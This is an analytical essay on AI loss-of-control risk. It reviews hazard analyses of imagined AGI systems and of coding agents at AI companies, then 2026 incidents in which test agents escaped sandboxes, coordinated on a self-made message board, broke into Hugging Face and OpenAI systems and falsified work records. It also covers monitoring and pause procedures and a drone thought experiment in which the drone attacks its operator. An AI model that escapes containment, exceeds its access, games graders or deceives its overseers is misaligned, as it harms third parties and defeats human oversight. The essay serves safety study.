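The researchers designed MILTON in three online workshops. Six of them then spent two days drawing the networks. The final networks had five main tasks, 33 agents and 41 kinds of information. One analyst broke the links, a second reviewed the results, and the rest of the team then revised them.

They found 363 risks, 141 from the links between tasks and 222 from the links between agents. One risk could belong to several categories. Of the 363, 183 affected safety, 132 efficiency, 21 the environment and 18 the economy, while 73 concerned public relations and 21 concerned MILTON removing itself from human control.

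Many of the individual risks are sensible but unsurprising. If MILTON doesn't pass crash data to manufacturers, they can't use the data to design safer cars. If it doesn't tell drivers about traffic, they choose slow routes. The risks to human control are more interesting. If the controllers don't receive MILTON's plans, for instance, or an account of what it is aware of, they can't tell whether its intentions still match its instructions. McLean and colleagues therefore want an AGI's human controllers to have access to its data, simulations and plans, so that they have the same information it does.

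This requirement would also apply to the aircraft, whose controller needs to see a planned attack before it happens. But as Bainbridge argued, people cannot check every decision made by a faster, better-informed machine. The controller would need a short list of important planned actions, such as entering a new area or attacking a new kind of target. Somebody would have to choose what belongs on that list and test whether the AGI reported its plans accurately.

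McLean and colleagues describe the effect on learning and improvement as a core finding. They sorted the risks by whether missing information would hold back MILTON, the road system or both. These three groups add up to 362 of the 363 risks, so knowing that a risk affects learning and improvement does not help anyone decide which risks to deal with first.

Public relations was a critical task partly because of how the researchers drew the task network. They made it one of only five main tasks and linked it to all the others, so breaking links was bound to produce many public relations risks. A different team might have treated it as a small part of running the system and found far fewer. The network's high density also depends on how the team drew it. Density is the share of possible links that exist. Five tasks allow 20 one-way links, and the team drew 15, giving a density of 0.75. If they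 had mapped MILTON's 37 sub-tasks instead, the density would probably have been much lower, even though the system would have been the same.

The number of links in the social network is also puzzling. According to the paper, the network includes only links to and from MILTON. With 33 agents, there could be at most 64 such links, 32 in each direction, but the paper reports 546. Presumably the team drew links between the other agents too but broke only MILTON's, since the paper lists leaving out the others as a limitation. If so, the analysis misses any accident that starts with a broken link between, say, the police and an ambulance service.

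### Five kinds of risk

Salmon and colleagues sorted the aircraft's risks into five categories in 2024. The explanations below use the terms in their usual sense and apply them to the convoy.

**Sub-optimal performance.** The aircraft does its job badly, for example by failing to recognise an ambush.

**Goal alignment.** The aircraft does its job well but harms something else people value. For example, it clears the road of every vehicle that could be a threat, including a school bus.

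**Super-intelligence.** The aircraft has become so much more capable than its controllers that they can no longer understand or restrain it. They might approve a plan whose real purpose none of them can see.

**Over-control** could cover both the AGI taking over decisions that belong to the commander and people restricting the AGI so tightly that it can't respond to an attack in time.

**Enfeeblement** occurs when people come to depend on the AGI and lose the ability to do without it. For example, after years of automated escorts, no one at the base remembers how to plan a convoy's defence.

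Salmon and colleagues think existing defence design processes can manage most of the sub-optimal performance risks. Militaries already specify what a weapon must do, test whether it does it, and fix the faults. The other four categories need new controls. The team says conventional safety management has never encountered two of them, goal alignment and super-intelligence.

Conventional safety management relies on tests that compare the aircraft's behaviour with a specification. An aircraft that pursues a badly chosen goal may pass every test until it meets a situation that the specification did not foresee. Safety management also assumes that the people in charge can understand the system well enough to correct it, an assumption that fails for a super-intelligent system.

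Goal alignment is an older problem than this suggests. The computer at the English chemical reactor also followed its rule exactly, in a situation that the rule did not fit. An AGI, however, can find its own means to a goal, including means that involve its supervisors. The reactor's computer could not have worked out that an operator might switch it off, let alone done anything about it.

In her objection, Bainbridge also anticipated part of the super-intelligence problem, but her computer had a fixed task and the people who ran the plant could replace it. The argument that AGI poses a new problem is strongest for a machine that can both outthink its supervisors and act to keep them from intervening, and people have little experience managing such a machine. Writing about war in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) predicts that AI beyond human abilities will arrive within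 a decade and immediately disrupt all strategic thought. The case for new safety controls does not depend on this much broader claim.

### Where the controls would go

Salmon and colleagues divide the controls they want into three groups, according to where each control applies. *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, the University of the Sunshine Coast research group's own account of its project, gives some examples.

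Controls on developers are meant to ensure that the people who design and build AGI make it safe. For the aircraft, a rule might require an independent team to test each new version before anyone arms it.

Controls inside the AGI include common sense, morals, operating procedures and decision rules. An engineer can write a decision rule, such as never attacking anything within 500 metres of a school. Common sense, however, is a goal that AI developers have pursued for decades, and listing it as a control doesn't help to achieve it. An AGI that can modify itself might remove a rule written only in its software. A physical lock on the weapons, opened from the ground, would be harder to remove, although the AGI might still persuade somebody to open it.

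The third group applies to the wider sociotechnical system and covers regulation, codes of practice, monitoring, maintenance and infrastructure. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons is one example. Another would be a requirement that the convoy's commander stay trained to run an escort without the AGI. This would address enfeeblement in the way Bainbridge proposed for plant operators.

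The grouping is useful because it exposes gaps. If a plan for the aircraft relies entirely on rules inside its software, a reviewer can see that nothing outside would stop the aircraft if those rules failed. But a plan can cover all three groups and still have poor controls. The team's project set out to design and test controls in each group, and testing is the difficult part while the AGI remains imaginary.

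### Ten experts disagree

In 2023, ten human factors researchers, including Salmon, wrote separate answers to three questions about the main risks of AGI and what their discipline could do about them. Six of the ten had worked on the aircraft studies. The ten agreed that human factors should have a role in developing advanced AI, but some of their answers directly challenge the studies.

Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University denied that AGI is possible. She argued that humans and AI are intelligent in different ways, and that AI cannot become a copy of a person, just as a person cannot acquire a dog's sense of smell. She preferred narrow systems that each do one thing reliably. Missy Cummings of George Mason University did not rule AGI out, but she was much more worried about people who think it has already arrived, such as Tesla drivers who climb into the back seat while the car drives.

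If Cooke is right, much of the analysis in the aircraft studies would still be useful to the convoy's commander. Even a narrow targeting system can perform badly, sacrifice civilians to achieve its assigned goal, take too many decisions away from people and leave them out of practice. Only the super-intelligence category clearly requires something like AGI.

Chris Baber of the University of Birmingham, who co-wrote the aircraft studies, rejected the idea that aligning AGI with human values can solve the problem. Alignment often means giving a machine goals that match what people want, for instance by having it score outcomes by how much people value them. Baber argued that human values are not clear and consistent enough for such scores. If people add a new score to counter bad behaviour, the AGI may find a way round it, and people would then need another. Having the AI infer people's values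 from their behaviour does not avoid the difficulty, because it still assumes that the behaviour follows from such a score.

The convoy illustrates Baber's objection. Nobody can say in advance how much extra danger to the drivers would justify a given danger to a family at a farm, and a commander who had to give a number would probably give a different one the next day. Baber prefers an ethics that judges the consequences of each case in context. People do make decisions that way, but it leaves engineers with very little to test. A designer could also accept his objection and keep a few firm limits, since banning attacks on a particular farm does not require scoring everything else.

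Peter Hancock of the University of Central Florida was the most pessimistic about his own discipline, although he had co-written the 2021 paper urging it to take part in AGI design. He thinks companies adopt human-centred design to make money and will drop it if it threatens their profits. Professional standards take years to agree, and AI development will continue in the meantime. Even if people impose limits, he expects an AGI to overcome them faster than anyone could notice.

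Better analysis alone won't give human factors experts more influence. The professional society HFES has asked Congress to require tests of whether AI in critical fields can detect and correct its own unexpected behaviour, and whether it helps the people monitoring it to notice its errors. This is much more specific than a call to involve human factors experts. But it is still a request, and Hancock's argument is about what happens when meeting such requests costs money.

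Scott McLean, the road study's lead author, had doubts about the methods. Most of them describe a system at one moment and take a long time to apply, so an AGI that learns quickly could change before the analysts finished. He also suspected that methods built around a hierarchy, such as STAMP, may not suit future systems organised as networks. He wanted researchers to combine the methods with computer simulations that can run a system many times under different conditions.

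The complaint about speed seems right, and it applies to McLean's own study as much as to STAMP. A map of the aircraft drawn before an update may omit a function that the aircraft has since acquired. The complaint about hierarchy is less convincing. Somebody must have the authority to recall the aircraft, however flexibly it cooperates with other machines, and a diagram that omits authority will not show whether the recall order can reach it. Simulation can explore far more combinations than a workshop can, but only from the assumptions that people give it.

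### What can an analysis of an imaginary system show?

Willison (2023) reproduced a report from a 2023 Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated test of an AI-controlled drone, together with a later correction explaining that the test was a "thought experiment". In the scenario, the drone had to destroy missile sites, but a human operator gave the final permission for each attack. Because its training had rewarded it for destroying the sites, the drone treated the operator's refusals as an obstacle and attacked the operator.

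The story would make a good entry in a Broken Nodes table, since the drone pursues one purpose at the expense of its operator's authority. Designers can learn from it even though nobody ran the simulation, and one obvious lesson is never to reward a machine for an attack that its operator has refused. Unlike a simulation, though, a thought experiment can't show how a particular system, trained in a particular way, actually behaves.

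The aircraft and road studies can establish conditional claims. For example, if the controller can't see the aircraft's plans, the controller can't stop a bad one in time. Such claims can be true of a machine that doesn't exist, and they are useful early, when a design is easy to change. But the studies can't establish how likely such failures are. One team listed the 363 risks in its own design, and that number doesn't measure how dangerous MILTON would be.

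It is also hard to tell how much of the findings came from the methods and how much from what the researchers already believed. In one of the road study's entries, MILTON does not receive its objectives, and the predicted result is that it may choose its own and leave human control. A conventional traffic computer with no objectives would probably stop or carry on with its old settings. The prediction depends on a belief about AGI that the team took from earlier writing on the subject. That belief may be correct, but breaking the link provides no evidence for it.

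Broken Links also covers only missing information, so it can overlook false information, which is where an AGI might be most dangerous. McLean and colleagues mention that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, persuaded a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to be a human with a vision impairment. If the convoy's aircraft similarly reported a harmless plan while following a different one, every link in the network would look intact. Analysts could fix this by also asking what happens if each item is wrong, late or misleading, though this would make the list much longer.

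McLean and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the team validated their models or risks, explaining that no one is building an AGI traffic manager, so there are no experts to ask. This explanation is only partly persuasive, because traffic engineers could have checked whether the links were realistic, and AI researchers could have checked the assumptions about how MILTON would behave. For the aircraft, military controllers could say which information they actually use when deciding to call off an attack.

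A stronger check would be to give a second team the same description of the aircraft but none of the first team's results. If both teams found the same serious risks, that would suggest the findings depend less on who did the analysis. Designers should not treat either list as complete if the two barely overlapped. Researchers could also try both methods on AI agents already in use, and then check records of what the agents did to see which predicted problems occurred and which problems nobody had predicted.

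## Coding agents inside an AI company: three hazard analyses

AI companies use their own models as coding agents to write the software they run on. These agents can change the company's code and infrastructure, and possibly the tests used to decide whether a later model is safe. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) asked whether three methods from older safety-critical industries could find dangers in this setting that tests of the model alone would miss. These agents exist, unlike the combat aircraft and MILTON, but the company in the study is a composite.

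A company has lost control, by their definition, when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to its code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment in time to prevent serious harm to the company or society. Suppose an agent weakens a security setting at noon, and someone must restore it by one o'clock to keep intruders out. If the company's engineers usually need until three, the company has lost control in this sense, even though the agent would obey them.

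Some other writers reserve the term for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others extend it to temporary deviations from intended behaviour. The definition with a deadline is more practical, because a company can measure how long it takes to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. The deadline is harder to establish, since it depends on a harm that has not happened.

### A company assembled from public documents

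The team based its company on what AI developers publish, California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act. The main sources were the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in which each company describes the dangerous capabilities it looks for and the safeguards it will add. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, such frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

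The composite company is fairly careful. AI monitors read the agents' sessions and pass suspicious cases to a small human team. People review code before it enters the shared codebase, and commands outside a permitted list usually need human approval. At least some agents work in sandboxes (restricted computing environments). Some of these details are based on real figures. OpenAI reported monitoring about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with human review roughly 30 minutes later. It also reported about 1,000 moderately serious alerts in five months.

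This exact combination of safeguards may not exist at any real company. Pooling the sources can also hide a gap, because one developer's description may fill in what another left out. The results are therefore hypotheses for a company to check against its own arrangements.

### Reading safety frameworks as a design

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which C. H. Fleming set out in a 2015 MIT thesis, is for systems that exist only as a description of how they should operate. AI companies publish no single description of that kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources. They made a table with a row for each control relationship, recording who acts, what they do, what they act on and what feedback they receive. Where the sources lacked this information, they wrote "absent" instead of guessing.

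Next, they compared the requirements implied by the table with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts. They classified each requirement as met, violated or unknown, and wanted companies to disclose whatever was unknown.

The team found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the table's 21 rows. The companies say much less about who is in charge than about monitoring, access control and code review, which they describe in some detail. Most of the gaps in those three areas therefore concern quantities, such as whether a review after 30 minutes is soon enough for an agent that acts in seconds.

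Four actions have no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model can use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

SB 53 requires the risk assessments, the summaries and the incident reports. Incident reports are due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The company has the legal duty, but a particular person has to recognise the incident and decide that the 24 hours have begun.

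Four safeguards also have rules with no named author: access controls, the list of permitted commands, the sandboxes, and automated tests that flag code changes affecting security. Suppose a company grants an agent 40 exceptions to its access rules over a year, each for a good reason. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so none would see that the agent could now reach almost everything. Someone has to be responsible for the whole policy to notice that.

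Carlucci and colleagues also found that a named safety executive can allow staff to use a model before its audit is complete, but that nobody has a matching power to narrow its use. The second claim seems too strong, because another row of their own table lists the same executive as able to restrict deployment as well as authorise it. The remaining gap is narrower and concerns models already in use. The sources mention some ability to pause or restrict such a model, but not who would do it or what information would prompt them.

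Companies may have filled these roles without saying so, as the team acknowledges. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on safeguards before deployment and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, so somebody there can stop work. But an outsider still can't tell who would restrict a coding agent that misbehaved overnight, or whether that person would need an executive's approval first.

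Some of the 50 gaps may have closed since. The team read version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic had revised four more times by 8 July. One revision authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, to request external review of the company's risk reports. An external reviewer could discover that a policy has no owner, but the company would still have to appoint one. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its main framework. Checking a new version against an existing table should take far less work than building the table did.

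### A stop command that comes too late

The team's second method was STPA, the four-step method used in the Orlando example. Here the control structure has only three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. The agent counts as a controller because it changes the codebase, though the two human controllers can give it commands. The team identified eight hazards, and the table covers one of them.

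| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy |
| Constraint | The safeguards must always match or exceed them; if they fall short, the company must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or limit what the model may do |
| Unsafe control action | The safety team shuts down the agent only after it has produced harmful output |
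| Loss scenario: procedural delay | The team knows it should act, but the decision procedure takes too long |
| Loss scenario: delayed feedback | The warning exists, but it waits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches the team |

Suppose an agent makes a harmful change at 10:00 and finishes its session at 11:00. Monitoring starts only when the session ends, and human review takes 30 minutes, so the safety team learns of the change at 11:30. A manager approves the shutdown at 11:50. Everyone has followed the procedure and the shutdown works, but automated systems may have deployed the change during those 110 minutes. The company must therefore be able to reverse the change as well as stop the agent.

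A late shutdown can involve two hazards on the team's list: the agent works faster than its overseers can respond, and a safeguard no longer matches the model. A 110-minute response might have been adequate for an earlier model that proposed one change a day and waited for an answer. When the company replaces that model with one that works alone for hours, the old procedure no longer matches.

The control structure also includes no controller who can strengthen the safeguards, a problem that the paper does not discuss. The constraint requires someone to strengthen the safeguards or limit the model. The engineer can change the agent's permissions, but the safety team can only shut the agent down or replace its output with that of a trusted model. In a real company, senior managers would probably be responsible for strengthening the safeguards, but the three-controller diagram leaves them out.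 A fuller analysis would include them and examine what they know about the model's capabilities when they decide.

### How safeguards wear down

The team's third method, safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm even when every control works as designed. Analysts divide the work into functions, note how each one's output affects the others, and consider what happens when several vary at once within their acceptable ranges. The combined effect is called "resonance."

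Carlucci and colleagues used six functions. Four are day-to-day activities: developers set tasks and submit the results, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated checks decide whether to accept it, and the monitoring team looks for suspicious behaviour. The other two provide the computing infrastructure and set the policies. Policy-setting is especially important because it affects all four day-to-day activities at once.

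In their main example, the company's safeguards weaken over several months. Staff grant permission exceptions and don't withdraw them. They remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The review requirements stay the same while the agents produce more and more code, so reviewers have less time for each change. Nobody updates the agents' standing instructions after a model upgrade. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but the safeguards all weaken together because the same pressures drive every decision, including the wish to work faster, fatigue from false alarms, and growing trust in the agents.

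Suppose, for illustration, that three independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous changes, so one in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check starts missing 20%, eight in 1,000 get through. The manager of any one check would see a modest decline in its performance, but the company's overall risk would be eight times higher. The risk would rise further if the checks also started to miss the same changes.

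The team describes three other ways safeguards could weaken. A model upgrade can suddenly change the agent's behaviour while the monitoring remains tuned to the old model. As agents write more of the codebase, including its tests and documentation, their systematic mistakes can become part of the standard for judging later work. The agent's explanation of its code can also anchor reviewers' judgment, the bias that Endsley describes. A company could test a simple remedy for this bias by having some reviewers read the code before the explanation.

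All of this is plausible, and the Moerdijk explosion shows that a safety argument can stop being valid without anyone noticing. But the team has not shown that any of it is happening at an AI company. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, and the researchers had only descriptions of how companies say they work. FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and machines doing their best in imperfect conditions. It doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works against its controls, so it can't replace research on that danger.

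### How much depends on the analysts

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that, as with the drone show, other analysts could find different hazards in the same material. They argue that the methods make analysts' judgements visible so others can check them, but it's unclear how many of the 50 gaps a second team would find.

The team also used language models in all three analyses. For STPA, one model generated about 250 loss scenarios, which the team says it verified independently, and another instance grouped them into 35 types. The team warns that this help may have skewed which scenarios received attention. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool that addresses part of this problem. Ordinary software creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the language model only fills in the slots. This prevents the model from skipping a combination,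 but someone still has to judge whether its answers are realistic, and the software creates no slots for a controller the analysts forgot to include.

People inside the companies are best placed to make that judgement. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) notes that STPA analysts typically consult designers, managers and operators, who know different parts of the system. Someone on a monitoring team could say within minutes whether alerts really wait in a queue.

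According to Carlucci and colleagues, tests of the model alone would not have produced any of their findings. This is almost true by definition, since such tests don't cover who reviews code or who owns a policy. An ordinary security audit would be a harder comparison, as would an experienced manager who spent a week asking who is responsible for what. Either might also have found the missing owners, but they seem less likely to have found several safeguards weakening together, because auditors usually check controls one at a time.

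### Are probabilities premature?

None of the three analyses shows how likely a failure is, or which gap a company should close first. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that would. Probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear and aerospace industries use, breaks an accident into events, estimates the probability of each, and combines these probabilities into an overall risk.

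Their version begins with a broad list of the AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and means of acting on the world, along with the parts of society it could affect. For each item, assessors ask what harm would be possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be. They consider harm from the system's competence as well as its mistakes, and trace the steps from the system to the people affected. They then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. A "report card" combines the results.

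Wisakanto and colleagues prefer a rough answer about the whole range of risks to a precise answer about a few. They criticise safety frameworks for lacking measurable thresholds, and safety cases for letting their writers choose a narrow context in which the system looks safe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) also argues for using numbers, because a regulator can compare them with a limit and experts can see exactly where they disagree. For example, two experts may both call an event "unlikely" when one means 10% and the other means 0.1%.

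Carlucci and colleagues think this is premature for loss of control because there is no established way to break it down into steps, no catastrophic case has ever happened, and tests of a model's tendency to misbehave are still immature. They contrast loss of control with cyberattacks, for which analysts have a standard catalogue of techniques and decades of records. One of the four, Jakub Kryś, has helped to build numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, so the team does not object to numerical modelling in general.

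The lack of past catastrophes is the weakest of these reasons taken alone. A 1975 American study of nuclear reactors estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident by combining the probabilities of smaller events. Smaller failures involving AI agents happen too, as the incidents of summer 2026 showed. The lack of a breakdown into steps is a more serious obstacle, because without one nobody knows which small failures to count or how to combine them.

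Broad probability bands don't fully solve this. Suppose a path to loss of control has four steps, and assessors can say only that each has a probability between 1% and 10%. If the steps are independent, the overall probability is between one in 100 million and one in 10,000. A regulator with a limit of one in a million could not tell whether the company had met it. The true probability could be above that range if the steps tend to succeed together, as they might when the same capable model carries out all of them.

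The two sides are closer than their papers suggest. Wisakanto, Kryś and Fillingham later joined eight others in writing *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop with 22 experts. It supports numerical models but warns that adding detail can create a false sense of accuracy when data are poor. It also acknowledges that nobody can show a model of catastrophes is valid without comparing it with real outcomes, which the model is meant to prevent.

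Simulations are a partial solution. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes a risk score and compares it with how often AI systems fail in contained scenarios. If the score matches the failure rates, that would be useful evidence about the systems' behaviour, but it would not show whether a real company's reviewers were overworked.

Carlucci and colleagues are right not to calculate an overall probability from public documents, but declining to rank their findings seems too cautious. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different estimates of expected damage and still show that the same safeguard would help most. Some choices don't need a model. For example, naming the person who can restrict an agent takes little effort, and every later response depends on it.

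Companies can also collect useful numbers without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking how much agent activity the monitors cover, the time from alert to intervention, how much code each reviewer handles, and the number and age of permission exceptions. They would publish only summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker. If the time from alert to intervention rose from 30 minutes to two hours in a year when the agents were getting faster, the auditor would have good reason to ask for changes.

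## AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to, and the company took nine days to learn that they were responsible. Two other cases came to light by September. An OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Anthropic's models had breached outside organisations during tests. These cases provide actual dates for judging how long an AI company might take to notice and stop an agent, which Carlucci and colleagues could only reason about in their study of coding agents.

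### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes without direct internet access and, to measure the most its models could do, switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking software. Most of the damage in the break-in was done by a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month.

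Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a shared message board. The agents had set up the board themselves, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. The three came from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI.

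The agents' attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, and OpenAI's version of the scoring software did not check how they had obtained them. But the agents expected such a check, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

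The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to tests like this one, according to an account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). They had enough access to do much more. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several of its computing clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

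### Six weeks of warnings

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test and using a shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

According to OpenAI's account, the alert reached people who found the right cause two weeks before the break-in, when they still had time to act. In STPA terms, they received the feedback, but their advice shows that they did not understand the hazard.

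The agents then overloaded the shared service, which went down on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, closed the security hole and rebuilt it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July the agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board.

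The repair closed one security hole but did not remove the agents' reason to look for another. The responders of 27 June had already identified the message board, but their finding evidently did not reach the leaders handling the incident. OpenAI says those leaders did not know about the board or see why it mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

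OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on most of its coding agents and many training runs, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That result is probably generous, since OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident. Still, leaving the monitor off is harder to justify than leaving off the safeguards that block attacks, because the monitor could have run without interfering with the agents and spoiling the measurement.

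### Who noticed, and who could stop it

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, but it was slow to do so. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's later report, several security tools gave signals during the attack, but nothing combined them or raised their priority. The break-in also started on a Saturday. Hugging Face's security team cut the agents' network access on 13 July, about 58 hours after the agents first extracted secrets from its servers. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

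Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack while responding to a breach of its own systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual account activity caused by agents breaking into OpenAI's internal systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response, which suggested that both companies were investigating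 the same attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

The prototype remained in use after the tests stopped. On 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down everything using that family of models. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down one more version it had since found. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt tests across the whole company by type of task or agent, which it evidently lacked in July.

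Carlucci and colleagues found that the paperwork did not name who could order a pause. The events of 27 June suggest that this omission mattered in practice, because a decision with serious consequences fell to whoever was on call. OpenAI now promises to define who can pause a run and who can approve restarting it.

Some agents did not join the attack. One wrote in its reasoning that the break-in was "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. These agents could have given useful warnings, but OpenAI describes no channel for them to alert a person. OpenAI plans to reward models for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task looks broken, which would remove one reason to keep trying to complete it.

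Nearly everything known about the alerts and decisions comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices, took no payment apart from free use of its models, and saw more than a thousand transcripts. But OpenAI set the scope of their investigation, which excluded its own response to the incident, and could remove non-public information from their report. There was also so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their report is therefore fairly good evidence about what the agents did, but contains little about what OpenAI's staff did.

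METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Wijk and colleagues needed an invitation to investigate, whereas the NTSB could investigate the Orlando drone show without the operator's consent.

### Longer delays in the other cases

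The Hugging Face attack came to light faster than the other two cases. An OpenAI agent opened the non-public Medicare files on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April.

| Case | First breach | Developer learned of it | Developer disclosed it | Breach to disclosure |
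|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July to Hugging Face, 21 July to the public | 9 days |
| Medicare | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the Australian government | 84 days |
| Anthropic's tests | April | By 30 July | 30 July, to the public | 3 to 4 months |

Hugging Face's own security team caught the intrusion and published its findings, which OpenAI could compare with its own evidence. If the agents had instead entered a small company that never noticed, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn of the intrusion.

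In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least six weeks to find out what its agent had done, perhaps because the records of so many agents are hard to search. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. The speed of AI cannot explain this second delay, because by then people only had to decide to report what they knew.

### What OpenAI paused

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and locked away the prototype. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, OpenAI said its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It restarted the largest run two days later.

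OpenAI also now requires reasoning monitors to cover all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The new rule makes uncertainty a reason to pause a run. On 27 June the default was to continue, and staff let the run go on because they saw no need to stop it. The rule is probably the most important change on OpenAI's list, and it needs no new technology.

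The changes did not prevent another containment failure. OpenAI reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. This time the company disclosed the failure within five days. It stopped that run and, by 25 September, had announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

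### Duties to report

California's 15-day reporting rule in SB 53 may not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

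It is debatable whether the July agents did this. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained successful, small-scale falsification. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, and that the agents were mostly trying to fool automated graders rather than people. The two statements may refer to different records. A regulator would need to resolve this, because oversight after the fact depends on records that agents cannot alter. Based on the known facts, the Medicare case fits none of the Californian categories.

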